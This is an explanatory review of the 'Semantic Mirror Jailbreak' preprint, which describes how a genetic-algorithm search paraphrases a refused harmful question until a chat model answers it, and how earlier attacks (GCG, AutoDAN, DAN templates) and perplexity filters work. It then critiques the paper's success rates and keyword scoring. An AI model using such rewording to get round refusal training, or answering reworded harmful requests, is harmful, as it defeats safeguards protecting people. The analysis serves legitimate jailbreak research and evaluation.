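# Semantic Mirror Jailbreak: a genetic-algorithm attack that rewords the harmful question

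## Jailbreak prompts before SMJ, and the problem it set out to solve

Semantic Mirror Jailbreak (SMJ) is a method for getting a chat model to answer a question that its developers trained it to refuse. A program generates many paraphrases of the question, tries them on the model, and looks for one that gets an answer while staying as close as possible in meaning to the original. *Semantic Mirror Jailbreak* treats these two goals as an optimisation problem and solves it with a genetic algorithm, a search method inspired by natural selection. Xiaoxia Li, Siyuan Liang, Jiyi Zhang, Han Fang, Aishan Liu and Ee-Chien Chang posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 21 February 2024 and revised it on 27 February.

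No peer-reviewed version of *Semantic Mirror Jailbreak* (Li et al., 2024) seems to exist. The arXiv record gives no journal reference, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper only as a preprint. So does an online list of second author Siyuan Liang's publications, which runs to April 2026. Several of Liang's other 2024 preprints appear on that list twice, as a preprint and as a journal or conference paper, but SMJ appears once. The first version of the paper had "Anonymous Authors" in place of names, as manuscripts for blind review do, so the six researchers may well have submitted it somewhere, but these records show no acceptance.

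### Refusal training and jailbreak prompts

A large language model learns from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, and some of that text is objectionable. As Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developers therefore fine-tune the model, often on people's ratings of its replies, so that it stops producing harmful content on request. A user who then asks for something dangerous gets a refusal, typically an apology and a sentence about what the model cannot do. The model can still produce the material, but refusal training makes it much less likely to do so when someone asks directly.

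A jailbreak prompt is an input written to make a model answer a question it has been trained to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand and shared them on Reddit and Discord. The best-known family is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asks the model to play a character with no restrictions. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 2022 Reddit post. The DAN text is a jailbreak template, meaning text placed around the original question, which is the harmful question the attacker wants answered, stated in plain words. The same template can be used with many questions. To explain why such texts work, Liu and colleagues cite Alexander Wei and co-authors, who attribute it to competition between the general capability and the safety that training instils. A template can set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

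Attacks differ in how much access they need to the model under attack. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals. These usually include its weights, the numbers set by training, and therefore its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which an output would change if an input changed slightly. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. Some attackers lack the weights but can see the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes a probability for every possible next word. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) classify these attacks as white-box in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*.

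An attacker with full white-box access hardly needs a jailbreak. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training by fine-tuning. The practical worry is closed commercial models that return only text. To jailbreak one, an attacker has to either search for a prompt using only the model's answers, or find a prompt on an open model and hope that it transfers.

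### GCG and the perplexity filter

Handwritten templates take labour, and in July 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the work with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the original question as it stands and appends a string of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model processes text. The search concerns itself only with how the reply begins. If the question were "How do I bake bread?", the aim would be a reply that opens "Sure, here is how to bake bread", because a model that has started that way tends to carry on. Zou and colleagues write this as a loss, a number that the search tries to make small:

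loss = −log P(agreeable opening | question + appended string)

At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every token in the string and uses it to shortlist promising replacements for each position. Because the gradient only approximates how a swap would change the loss, GCG draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best one. In the version that Jain and colleagues studied, the string had 20 tokens, and the search ran for 500 steps on two models together, which required 513,000 model evaluations.

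Nothing in that loss rewards readable text, and GCG's strings usually look like gibberish. This gives a defender something to look for. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

so a perplexity of 40 means that the tokens had, as a geometric average, a probability of one in 40. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example computed with GPT-2, an older and freely available model. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 and "This film is bad" about 237. "This film is goodd", with one letter too many, comes to 1,045. The typo barely affects the meaning and multiplies the perplexity by more than seven, while the swap from good to bad reverses the meaning at much less cost. Perplexity tracks fluency and is nearly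 blind to what a sentence is about.

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary English. The filter therefore lets plainly worded harmful requests like these through and relies on the model to refuse them. It is meant only to catch the strings that GCG appends to requests, and across five open models it let through between 0 and 1 per cent of GCG prompts. A second variant, which checks the text in windows of ten tokens so that a long fluent passage cannot hide a short stretch of nonsense, let none through.

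GCG does not adapt well to perplexity filtering. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity term to the loss to find strings that were both effective and fluent, but the optimiser could not achieve both. Once the strings reliably passed the plain filter, the attack did little better than the bare request, and only about 20 per cent of the strings passed the windowed version. The filter's weakness is that it also flags ordinary prompts, on average 6 per cent of them with the plain version and 9 per cent with the windowed one. Jain and colleagues call the loss of one benign query in ten untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to other checks instead of discarding them.

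*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a later test of this defence against a different kind of attack, in which instructions are hidden in emails that Google's Gemini models retrieve. The perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that writes readable text.

### AutoDAN

AutoDAN, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2023, exploits exactly that gap. It searches automatically, as GCG does, but among readable templates, and the search is a genetic algorithm. (A gradient-based attack by Zhu and colleagues has the same name, and Yi and colleagues discuss that one. SMJ's point of comparison is the AutoDAN of Liu and colleagues.)

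A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations. A fitness function scores each candidate. Selection then picks parents for the next generation, usually at random but with better odds for higher scores, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a new candidate, and mutation makes a small random change to a candidate. The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping rule, such as a limit on the number of generations. The method does not require gradients, so it suits text, which changes in discrete steps, such as when two paragraphs exchange sentences.

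In AutoDAN, the candidates are templates. A language model creates the first generation by rewriting a handwritten DAN prompt many times. The best templates pass unchanged into the next round. Others exchange sentences at several break points, and the language model mutates some of the results by rewriting them. The search stops when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusal keywords, such as "I am sorry", or when the iterations run out. The same list is used to calculate the usual measure of such attacks, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of original questions for which the attack counts as successful. Liu and colleagues call this basic version AutoDAN-GA. A more elaborate version, AutoDAN-HGA, also searches over individual words.

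The templates do come out readable. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, and for attacks on Llama-2, Meta's open chat model, they report:

| Prompts used against Llama-2 | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Handwritten DAN | 23.0 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 40.1 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 54.4 |
| GCG | 1,027.6 |

When Liu and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of the models, AutoDAN's success rates did not change, while GCG's fell to zero on Llama-2 and by more than half on the other two models. Perplexity depends on length as well as fluency, because a short sentence gives the model little context from which to predict the next word. "This film is good" scores 137, more than three times AutoDAN-GA's 40, though it is no less natural than a page of role-play instructions. The gap between 40 and GCG's 1,028 is still far too wide for length to explain.

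AutoDAN's fitness function is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, which is the log of the probability that the target model assigns to an agreeable opening. This score is useful because it captures partial progress. If a template raises the probability of "Sure, here is how to bake bread" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still refuse, but the score rises and the search can build on that template. The replies alone would not reveal this progress, since both would be refusals. AutoDAN needs no gradients, but it does need the model's probabilities for words the model may never output, and a service that returns only text does not supply them. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) therefore lists AutoDAN as an attack that assumes white-box access. To attack GPT-3.5, a closed model, Liu and colleagues reused prompts they had evolved on Llama-2.

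SMJ was therefore not the first attack to evolve prompts with a genetic algorithm, or the first to do so without access to the model's internals. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups AutoDAN with two other genetic attacks, Open Sesame and GPTFuzzer, and Open Sesame is a black-box method from 2023. SMJ is also a black-box method, and *JailbreakZoo* (2024) places it among the evolutionary attacks, which are used when an attacker cannot access the model's parameters. SMJ's novelty is that it evolves rewordings of the harmful question.

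### The case against templates

By early 2024, then, automatic attacks could produce fluent prompts. Li and colleagues object that fluency is not enough, because a fluent template still makes the whole prompt very unlike the question inside it. Their measure of likeness is a sentence embedding. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of that many dimensions, and its training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar directions. Cosine similarity compares two such arrows, a and b, by the angle between them:

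similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The questions "How do I bake bread at home?" and "What is a good way to make a loaf in my own kitchen?" share no words, but a good embedding model will place them close together. With invented arrows of only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3), their similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A question about train times might be at (4, −3), which would give it a similarity of 0 to the first question.

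If the bread question comes at the end of a 400-word story in which a retired sea captain trains a ship's cook, every sentence can still be good English, so a perplexity filter should not flag it. But the embedding of the whole prompt represents the captain, the ship and the cook as well as the bread, so it is far from the embedding of the question alone. Putting a harmful question in a jailbreak template has the same effect. Li and colleagues conclude that such prompts cannot get past defences that set a threshold on simple semantic measures.

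*Semantic Mirror Jailbreak* also argues that existing attacks need the template, because the model refuses the question on its own. If so, the same text that gets the model to answer would also make the attack detectable. The paper claims a negative correlation between a prompt's "semantic meaningfulness" and its success rate, such that the two "cannot be optimized together". The introduction infers this correlation from the way templates work and doesn't measure it. It also uses "semantic meaningfulness" for two different properties, whether a person can understand the prompt and how close the prompt is to the original question. AutoDAN's templates are understandable but not close to the original question, and SMJ's argument rests mainly on closeness.

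Semantic Mirror Jailbreak proposes dropping the template and using a paraphrase of the question as the jailbreak prompt. If the model answers some paraphrase but not the original wording, the attack can succeed with a prompt that stays similar to the question. The "mirror" in the title refers to this similarity.

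## How the search for a rewording works

SMJ takes an original question, Q, and returns one rewording of it. Li and colleagues define the search with two functions. S(Q, P) is the similarity between Q and a rewording P. M(P) is 1 if the target model answers P and 0 if it refuses, and a reply counts as an answer when it contains no phrase from the refusal keyword list. The problem is then to

maximise S(Q, P) over the rewordings P of Q, subject to M(P) = 1

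The formula has one goal, similarity, and one condition, that the model answers the rewording. Li and colleagues call this multi-objective optimisation, with similarity and a successful attack as the two goals, but that term usually refers to problems in which one goal has to give way to another and the solution is a range of compromises. Here, an answered rewording with a similarity of 0.60 is better than a refused one at 0.99. The formula also sets no minimum similarity, so if the model answers only one rewording, that rewording is the solution even if it barely resembles the question.

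The original question would score a perfect 1, but the pseudocode does not include it among the candidates. SMJ therefore looks for a rewording even when the model would have answered the original question.

### The first 1,100 candidates

SMJ makes the first 550 candidates by swapping words for synonyms. It borrows only the lists of substitutes from *Turn the Combination Lock* (Qi, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger later changes its output. The trigger in that paper is a combination of synonyms, which a trained component learns to choose. SMJ instead picks at random how many words to replace, which ones, and with what.

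Two words can replace each other if they are the same part of speech and share their sememes, which in linguistics are the smallest units of meaning. The sememes come from HowNet, a resource whose compilers labelled more than 100,000 English and Chinese words by hand. The match is not always good. Qi and colleagues show a line from a film review, "Almost gags on its own gore", becoming "Practically gags around its own gore". "Practically" works well for "almost", but "around" is a strange replacement for "on".

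SMJ allows up to 20 substitutes per word, whereas Qi and colleagues allowed at most five. For a question with five replaceable words, that raises the number of possible versions from 6^5 = 7,776 to 21^5, or about four million. The higher limit probably also lets in looser synonyms. To keep the candidates close to the original question, SMJ accepts only versions that reach a minimum similarity to it, and is meant to lower that minimum step by step if it cannot find enough. Li and colleagues give neither the starting minimum nor the step size.

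SMJ makes the other 550 candidates by running each of the first 550 through a neural network that rewrites a sentence to fit a given syntactic form. It picks one of ten forms at random each time. For example, "How do I bake bread?" might become "If I want to bake bread, what do I do?" SMJ also rewrites candidates that the target model has refused, since a new sentence structure may succeed where the synonyms failed.

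### Scoring, filtering and selection

Every candidate gets a similarity score from all-mpnet-base-v2, a freely available embedding model. SMJ keeps a candidate if the target model answers it and its similarity is within 0.1 of the best answered rewording so far. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three candidates:

| Similarity | Target model | Outcome | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
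| 0.9761 | answers | kept | 52.69% |
| 0.9737 | refuses | dropped | none |
| 0.8766 | answers | kept | 47.31% |

The best answered candidate scores 0.9761. The pseudocode subtracts 0.1 from this, so the cut-off is 0.8761, and the third candidate exceeds it by 0.0005. The paper's text gives the margin as "within k%", with k set to 10, which could also mean 10 per cent of the best score. That reading doesn't fit the example, because it would raise the cut-off to 0.9 × 0.9761 = 0.8785 and exclude the third candidate.

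SMJ then chooses parents for the next generation by roulette-wheel selection, in which a candidate's chance is its share of the total score:

chance of P = S(Q, P) / sum of S over all surviving candidates

For the first candidate, this is 0.9761 / (0.9761 + 0.8766) = 52.69 per cent. (The calculation is only an illustration. By default SMJ draws 12 parents, and when 12 or fewer candidates survive it uses them all.)

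The third candidate's score is close to the lowest that can survive, but it still gets nearly half the wheel because all surviving scores fall within a narrow band. Suppose 50 candidates survive, with scores spread evenly from 0.8761 to 0.9761. A purely random draw would give each a 2 per cent chance, while the roulette wheel gives the best 2.11 per cent and the worst 1.89 per cent. Nearly all the selection in SMJ therefore happens at the cut-off.

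AutoDAN favors high-scoring templates much more strongly. Liu and colleagues make a template's chance of becoming a parent proportional to e raised to its score. Since the score is the log-probability of an agreeable opening, a template that makes the opening a thousand times more likely is itself a thousand times more likely to become a parent.

### Later generations and the number of queries

SMJ rewrites each of the 12 parents in all ten syntactic forms, which gives 120 offspring, and scores and filters them as before. The surviving offspring replace their parents, while SMJ keeps a separate record of the best rewording found so far. The search ends when one of three things happens:

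- it has run for ten generations;
- the best similarity has not changed for three generations in a row;
- it has nothing new to work with, because every offspring repeats an earlier candidate or because no candidate in the initial population survived the filter.

It then returns the answered rewording with the highest similarity from any generation.

With these defaults, SMJ can generate at most 1,100 + 10 × 120 = 2,300 candidates for each question. If the best score never improves after the initial population, the search stops after three generations, with at most 1,100 + 3 × 120 = 1,460 candidates. If fewer than 12 candidates survive, they produce fewer offspring; the two survivors in the example above produce only 20.

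The number of candidates sent to the target model can be lower still. In the pseudocode, SMJ sorts each batch by similarity and works down from the top. Once the model answers a rewording, SMJ has the cut-off and can drop every candidate below it without querying the model. A model that refuses more often should require more queries, because SMJ has to go further down the list to get an answer. If the model refuses everything, SMJ sends it all 1,100 initial candidates and returns nothing.

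GCG's 513,000 model evaluations are not directly comparable with these figures, because each evaluation computes only the probability of a fixed opening, while each SMJ query requires the model to generate a reply.

### How genetic the algorithm is

SMJ's "crossover" step paraphrases a single parent instead of combining two. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from traditional crossover, but they keep the name and call the method a standard genetic algorithm. SMJ has no separate mutation step. Rewriting one candidate is itself closer to mutation, though the changes are larger than usual, so it would be more accurate to say that SMJ has mutation but no crossover.

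This limits the search. If one rewording of the bread question has a promising opening and another has a promising ending, crossover could join the two, but SMJ can only paraphrase each separately. Crossover is easier in AutoDAN because its templates are many sentences long and can exchange whole sentences without damaging the grammar, while a single question has no such obvious places to cut.

SMJ can reasonably be called an evolutionary search, since it has a population, a score, selection and successive generations. But its results depend heavily on the initial population, and the later generations add at most 7.6 percentage points to the ASR in Li and colleagues' own comparison.

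Unlike AutoDAN, SMJ needs only the target model's replies. An attacker can compute the similarity on their own computer, and the keyword check uses only the text of the reply.

The disadvantage is that SMJ, unlike AutoDAN, doesn't score partial progress. It drops a refused candidate however close the model came to answering, though each of the first 550 gets one paraphrase. SMJ therefore has to find at least one answered rewording more or less by luck before it can improve on anything, which is probably why the initial population is about nine times the size of a later generation.

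### What the similarity score can miss

The objective uses similarity to measure whether a rewording still asks the same thing, but embedding models measure this only roughly. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* describes all-mpnet-base-v2 as a general-purpose model trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. According to Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the training task was to pick a sentence's true partner from a set of randomly sampled sentences. Most random sentences are about something else, so a model can presumably do well by recognising the topic, without learning how much a "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

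The resulting scores generally track human judgement. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found a correlation of 0.86 between the model's scores and people's ratings on a standard collection of sentence pairs. But those ratings mostly reflect topic, and the scores are less reliable for negation. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" contradict each other, though they have the same topic and almost the same words. Cao tested whether ten embedding models would score a paraphrase of a sentence as closer to the original than a version with a simple negation added or removed. All-mpnet-base-v2 did so 71.45 per cent of the time, the lowest figure of the ten, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On a harder set, with three options that mixed negations and antonyms, it scored 31.32 per cent, slightly below the 33.33 per cent expected from guessing.

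Newer models make the same kind of mistake. Cao tested the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" against a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters had given a similarity score of 0.96. Eight of nine models rated the headline closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth rated the two equally close.

In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) used translations with deliberate errors to measure how strongly the score reacts to different changes in meaning. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the sensitivity was 0.98 when unrelated text replaced the translation, 0.14 for a negation, 0.07 for an antonym and 0.01 for a changed number. These figures are ratios, not the amounts by which the cosine score falls. Changing a recipe's baking time from 20 to 200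 minutes would hardly affect the score. When they trained the model further on negated sentences, its sensitivity to negation rose to 0.65, so the weakness is not inherent in sentence embeddings.

A similarity score that responds mainly to wording will give a higher rating to a reversal of a sentence than to a faithful restatement, because a reversal usually changes only one or two words, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. In its test sentences, natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, compared with about 0.06 for faithful full rewrites. The audit also tested a working software guard that used a similarity cut-off of 0.60 to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same. The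 guard let through all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608.

The test sets were small, and that guard used a different embedding model from SMJ's. Frias also found that the two strongest of the nine configurations tested distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. But SMJ does not control for shared words. It starts by replacing only some of the words in a question, so its candidates are likely to score high partly because they repeat the rest. A faithful paraphrase in entirely new words, such as the earlier one about making a loaf in one's own kitchen, could easily fall outside the 0.1 band.

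SMJ seems more likely to change a question's purpose than to negate it, since neither the synonym step nor the paraphrasing step is designed to insert a "not". For example, a model trained to refuse questions about baking might refuse "How do I bake bread?" but answer "How do I freeze bread?", which has the same topic and four of the same five words. If that rewording scored high enough, SMJ would count it as a success, even though the answer wouldn't help anyone who wanted to bake.

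The search makes such errors more likely to survive. Among hundreds of candidates, the model is most likely to answer those that have accidentally become harmless, and SMJ keeps only candidates that the model answers. Li and colleagues do not report having human readers check whether the final rewordings still ask the original questions.

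## Success rates on three open models, and how far to trust them

Li and colleagues tested SMJ with 100 questions about illegal or immoral acts, discrimination and toxic content. The questions come from *GPTFUZZER* (2023), a paper on another genetic attack, which took them from two open datasets. The targets were three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b and Guanaco-7b. Meta built the first, and other groups built the other two by fine-tuning Meta's open models. For comparison, they also gave the models the original questions unchanged and ran AutoDAN-GA.

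| ASR (%) | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Guanaco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 1.4 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 30.6 | 79.8 | 94.2 |
| SMJ | 66.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

To count as a success in this table, an SMJ prompt must also be more than 70 per cent similar to the original question. The mean similarity of SMJ's prompts, including the unsuccessful ones, was 73.4 per cent on Llama-2, 92.1 on Vicuna and 94.6 on Guanaco. AutoDAN-GA's means were between 4.7 and 6.5 per cent. This gap is expected because SMJ searches for prompts that score high on this measure, which AutoDAN-GA does not use.

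Llama-2 is the only hard target of the three. Vicuna answered about a third of the questions without any attack, and Guanaco nearly half. *GPTFUZZER* reports that the best single handwritten template succeeded against Vicuna-7B on 99 per cent of its questions, so SMJ's 98.6 per cent is notable only because SMJ uses no template.

The success rates are given in steps of 0.2 percentage points, but a single run on 100 questions can only produce whole percentages. They are probably averages over five runs, though the paper doesn't state this and gives no measure of spread. With 100 questions, a rate of 66 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points. SMJ's lead of 35 points over AutoDAN-GA on Llama-2 is far too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences in the paper could be.

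### The similarity floor and the genetic stage

Li and colleagues give no reason for setting the floor at 70 per cent, and the result on Llama-2 depends heavily on that choice. They report the ASR at several floors in their ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. In each cell below, the first figure is for the 1,100 initial rewordings alone and the second is for the full method.

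| Minimum similarity | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Guanaco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 60% | 82.0 / 89.0 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| 70% | 58.4 / 66.0 | 97.6 / 98.6 | 100 / 100 |
| 80% | 26.8 / 29.0 | 91.0 / 92.4 | 99.2 / 99.2 |
| 90% | 4.6 / 5.8 | 67.0 / 69.4 | 82.0 / 82.4 |

SMJ's headline success rate on Llama-2 would have been 89 per cent with a floor of 60 per cent, and 29 per cent with a floor of 80, slightly below AutoDAN-GA's 30.6. With a floor of 90 it would have been 5.8 per cent, not much better than the 1.4 for the original question. AutoDAN-GA would score zero at the 70 per cent floor, because none of its successful prompts reach it. The floor matters much less on Vicuna and Guanaco, where SMJ does far better than the original question even with a floor of 90.

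The genetic stage's largest gain, 7.6 points, comes on Llama-2 at the 70 per cent floor, where it also raises mean similarity from 71.2 to 73.4 per cent. The full method also generates up to 1,200 more candidates, so even this small gain may come from the extra tries rather than from evolution. Li and colleagues don't report giving the random rewording step the same number of extra tries, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

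The strangest result is in the top row, where SMJ runs without a floor and finds a successful rewording of every question on every model before the genetic stage begins. Either Llama-2's refusal training fails for at least one paraphrase of every question in the set, or some of the counted successes aren't real jailbreaks.

### Why SMJ can't be ranked against GCG or AutoDAN-HGA

Li and colleagues did not compare SMJ with GCG or with AutoDAN-HGA, the stronger version of AutoDAN. The only indirect comparison is through the AutoDAN paper, in which Liu and colleagues tested three older attacks, GCG, AutoDAN-GA and AutoDAN-HGA, on the 520 requests in AdvBench. On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 45.4 per cent of requests, AutoDAN-GA on 56.2 and AutoDAN-HGA on 60.8.

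The success rates in the two papers can't be compared directly, so SMJ's 66 per cent may not make it the strongest of the four. AutoDAN-GA appears in both papers, and it scored 56.2 per cent in one and 30.6 per cent in the other on nominally the same model. That 25.6-point difference comes from the test conditions, and it is about five times the 5.2-point gap between SMJ and AutoDAN-HGA.

The questions differ, of course, and there are other possible causes:

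- Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2 without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) and say that their algorithm does poorly when Llama-2 has a robust one. Li and colleagues don't say whether they used one.
- Li and colleagues generated AutoDAN-GA's replies in batches, which the original did not.
- They graded replies with a longer keyword list, which merges the lists from three papers and so includes words such as "never" and "OpenAI" that are not on AutoDAN's own list.

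The last of these might have put AutoDAN-GA at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues write that they otherwise kept its original settings. If those included the shorter list, its search would sometimes have stopped at a reply that the longer list then marked as a refusal. This could not have lowered SMJ's success rate, because the same list is used in its search and to grade its results. It is unclear from the paper which list AutoDAN-GA used.

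A comparison with one baseline also gives little basis for ranking attacks. *LASH* (2026) compared four black-box attacks on six target models and found that the strongest attack varied by model.

### Prompts moved to another model

Li and colleagues also tested the prompts found on one model against the other two. They compare the results only with AutoDAN-GA's and conclude that SMJ transfers better in most cases. A comparison with the original question is more useful, because an attacker can ask it with no extra effort.

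| Found on → tried on | Original question | SMJ, any similarity | SMJ, above the floor | AutoDAN-GA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 → Vicuna | 32.0 | 64.0 | 43.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama-2 → Guanaco | 47.0 | 55.2 | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| Vicuna → Llama-2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna → Guanaco | 47.0 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
| Guanaco → Llama-2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Guanaco → Vicuna | 32.0 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 15.2 |

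When rewordings found on Vicuna or Guanaco are tried on another model, they succeed about as often as the original question. This is perhaps to be expected, since they are on average more than 90 per cent similar to it. But it means SMJ did not find wordings that chat models in general are more likely to answer. Guanaco answered a particular rewording either because of something peculiar to Guanaco or by luck over many tries.

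The prompts found on Llama-2 are the exception, at least on Vicuna, where they double the success rate from 32 to 64 per cent. With the similarity floor, the rate is 43.6 per cent, but that counts the 34 questions without a close enough rewording as failures. Vicuna answered about two thirds of the 66 rewordings above the floor. This is the paper's best evidence that SMJ can find wordings that work on more than one model. However, these rewordings had drifted furthest from the original questions, so some may have worked because they ask for something milder.

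### What the keyword check counts

All of these figures depend on the refusal keyword list, which can mistake a useful answer for a refusal or a useless one for a success. A bread recipe that includes "you should never open the oven early" counts as a refusal because of the word "never". A reply that misunderstands the question and describes the history of bakeries counts as a success if it contains none of the keywords.

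AutoDAN acknowledges this problem and also reports results with GPT-4 rechecking the replies. AutoDAN-GA's success rate changed little, going from 56.2 per cent by keywords to 58.5 by GPT-4 on Llama-2, from 97.3 to 95.0 on Vicuna, and from 98.3 to 94.6 on Guanaco. Taken alone, this suggests that keywords are a reasonable shortcut.

A smaller check in the same paper is less reassuring. Liu and colleagues asked five people to judge Llama-2's replies to 50 GCG prompts and took the majority vote. The vote and the keyword check both gave a success rate of 14 per cent, or seven replies, but they agreed on only 76 per cent of the replies. They disagreed on the other 12, so their two sets of seven successes had only one reply in common. The people rejected the keyword check's other six successes and accepted six replies that contained a keyword. GPT-4 counted 12 successes and agreed with the people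 on 90 per cent of replies, so it accepted all seven of theirs and five that they had rejected.

The two kinds of error cancelled out in that total. In SMJ they can't be relied on to do so, because SMJ uses the check to choose its prompts. When a genuine answer contains "never", the search moves on to another rewording. When a useless reply contains no keyword, the search keeps the prompt that produced it. Suppose that one rewording in 200 gets a useless reply that passes the check. A single attempt would then produce a false success 0.5 per cent of the time, but over 1,100 independent attempts the chance of at least one is

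1 − 0.995^1100 ≈ 99.6 per cent

The one in 200 is an invented figure, and the real chance would be lower because rewordings of the same question are not independent. The similarity floor also removes some false successes. Still, false successes are enough to explain how a search could reach 100 per cent on every model without getting an answer to every question. The original question gets no such search, so some of the difference between 32 and 98.6 per cent on Vicuna may come from the number of attempts rather than from how well SMJ chooses its words.

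AutoDAN-GA has a milder form of the same problem. Its search also stops when a response passes a keyword check, but its fitness score steers the search towards actual compliance.

### What human raters and newer evaluators find

In January 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues, a different group from AutoDAN's, published *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, a much harsher assessment of keyword scoring. They ran five attacks on 200 AdvBench requests and had five graduate students judge the replies by majority vote. SMJ was not among the attacks, but the targets included the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises prompts for another, scored 47.5 per cent on Llama-2 by string matching and 5.5 per cent by human judgement. On Vicuna the figures were 72.5 and 18.5 per cent.

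ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request before placing it in a scenario, is the attack in that study most similar to SMJ. Its success rate on Llama-2 was 78.5 per cent by string matching and 15.5 per cent by human judgement. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* attributes some of ReNeLLM's failures to rewriting that changes what the request asks for, and SMJ's rewording could do the same.

These gaps can be reconciled with AutoDAN's recheck because the judges applied different standards. In AutoDAN's recheck, GPT-4 judged only whether a reply was essentially answering or refusing. The human raters in 2026 rejected replies that were off topic, too vague to use or factually wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model can easily comply with a request but give bad instructions, which would count as a success under AutoDAN's standard but not under the human raters'. AutoDAN's looser standard is reasonable for measuring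 whether a prompt defeats refusal training, though an off-topic reply shouldn't count as a success under either standard.

*MIST* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a later attack, is the closest thing to a recheck of SMJ. It tackles the same optimisation problem with the same embedding model and a similar keyword check, but changes words one at a time instead of using a genetic algorithm. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether the replies were harmful and practical. On Llama-3-8B, a successor to Llama-2, the full method scored 88 per cent by keywords and 85 by GPT-4o. Without the step that restores original words wherever the model will still answer, it scored 79 and 43. Across all six models tested, the gap between the keyword and GPT-4o scores was 3 to 7 points for the full method and 23 to 36 without that step. Zheng and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to rewordings whose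 meaning had drifted, which led to off-topic replies.

This suggests that keyword scores for rewording attacks can be fairly accurate if the rewordings stay close to the original, and badly inflated if they don't. SMJ also selects for close rewordings, and on Vicuna and Guanaco it mostly found them. Its Llama-2 prompts are more doubtful, because their mean similarity is only 73.4 per cent, and the third that fall below the similarity floor average about 62 per cent. The true share of questions that Llama-2 answered is probably below 66 per cent, but these studies don't show how far below.

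Li and colleagues could have used a better judge, the fine-tuned classifier that *GPTFUZZER* used to decide whether a reply was a successful jailbreak. Its training data came from 7,700 ChatGPT replies to the same 100 questions. However, keyword matching was still common in early 2024, and the practice has since changed. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026), Mu calls matching refusal phrases a weak proxy for compliance and compares six evaluators that recent work uses instead. JADES, which splits a harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best, agreeing with human labels on 92.3 per cent of one set of replies and 95.2 per cent of another. StrongReject, which first checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, reached 89.5 and 93.0 per cent.

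These evaluators also make mistakes. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8 per cent on the first set, which would be enough for a search with more than a thousand tries to exploit. A sound test of SMJ would therefore need one judge to guide the search and another, preferably human, to grade the final replies against the original questions.

### Replication and later attacks

No published study seems to have rerun SMJ or tested it on newer models. The 2024 survey *JailbreakZoo* describes the method and repeats the paper's claims about its success rates.

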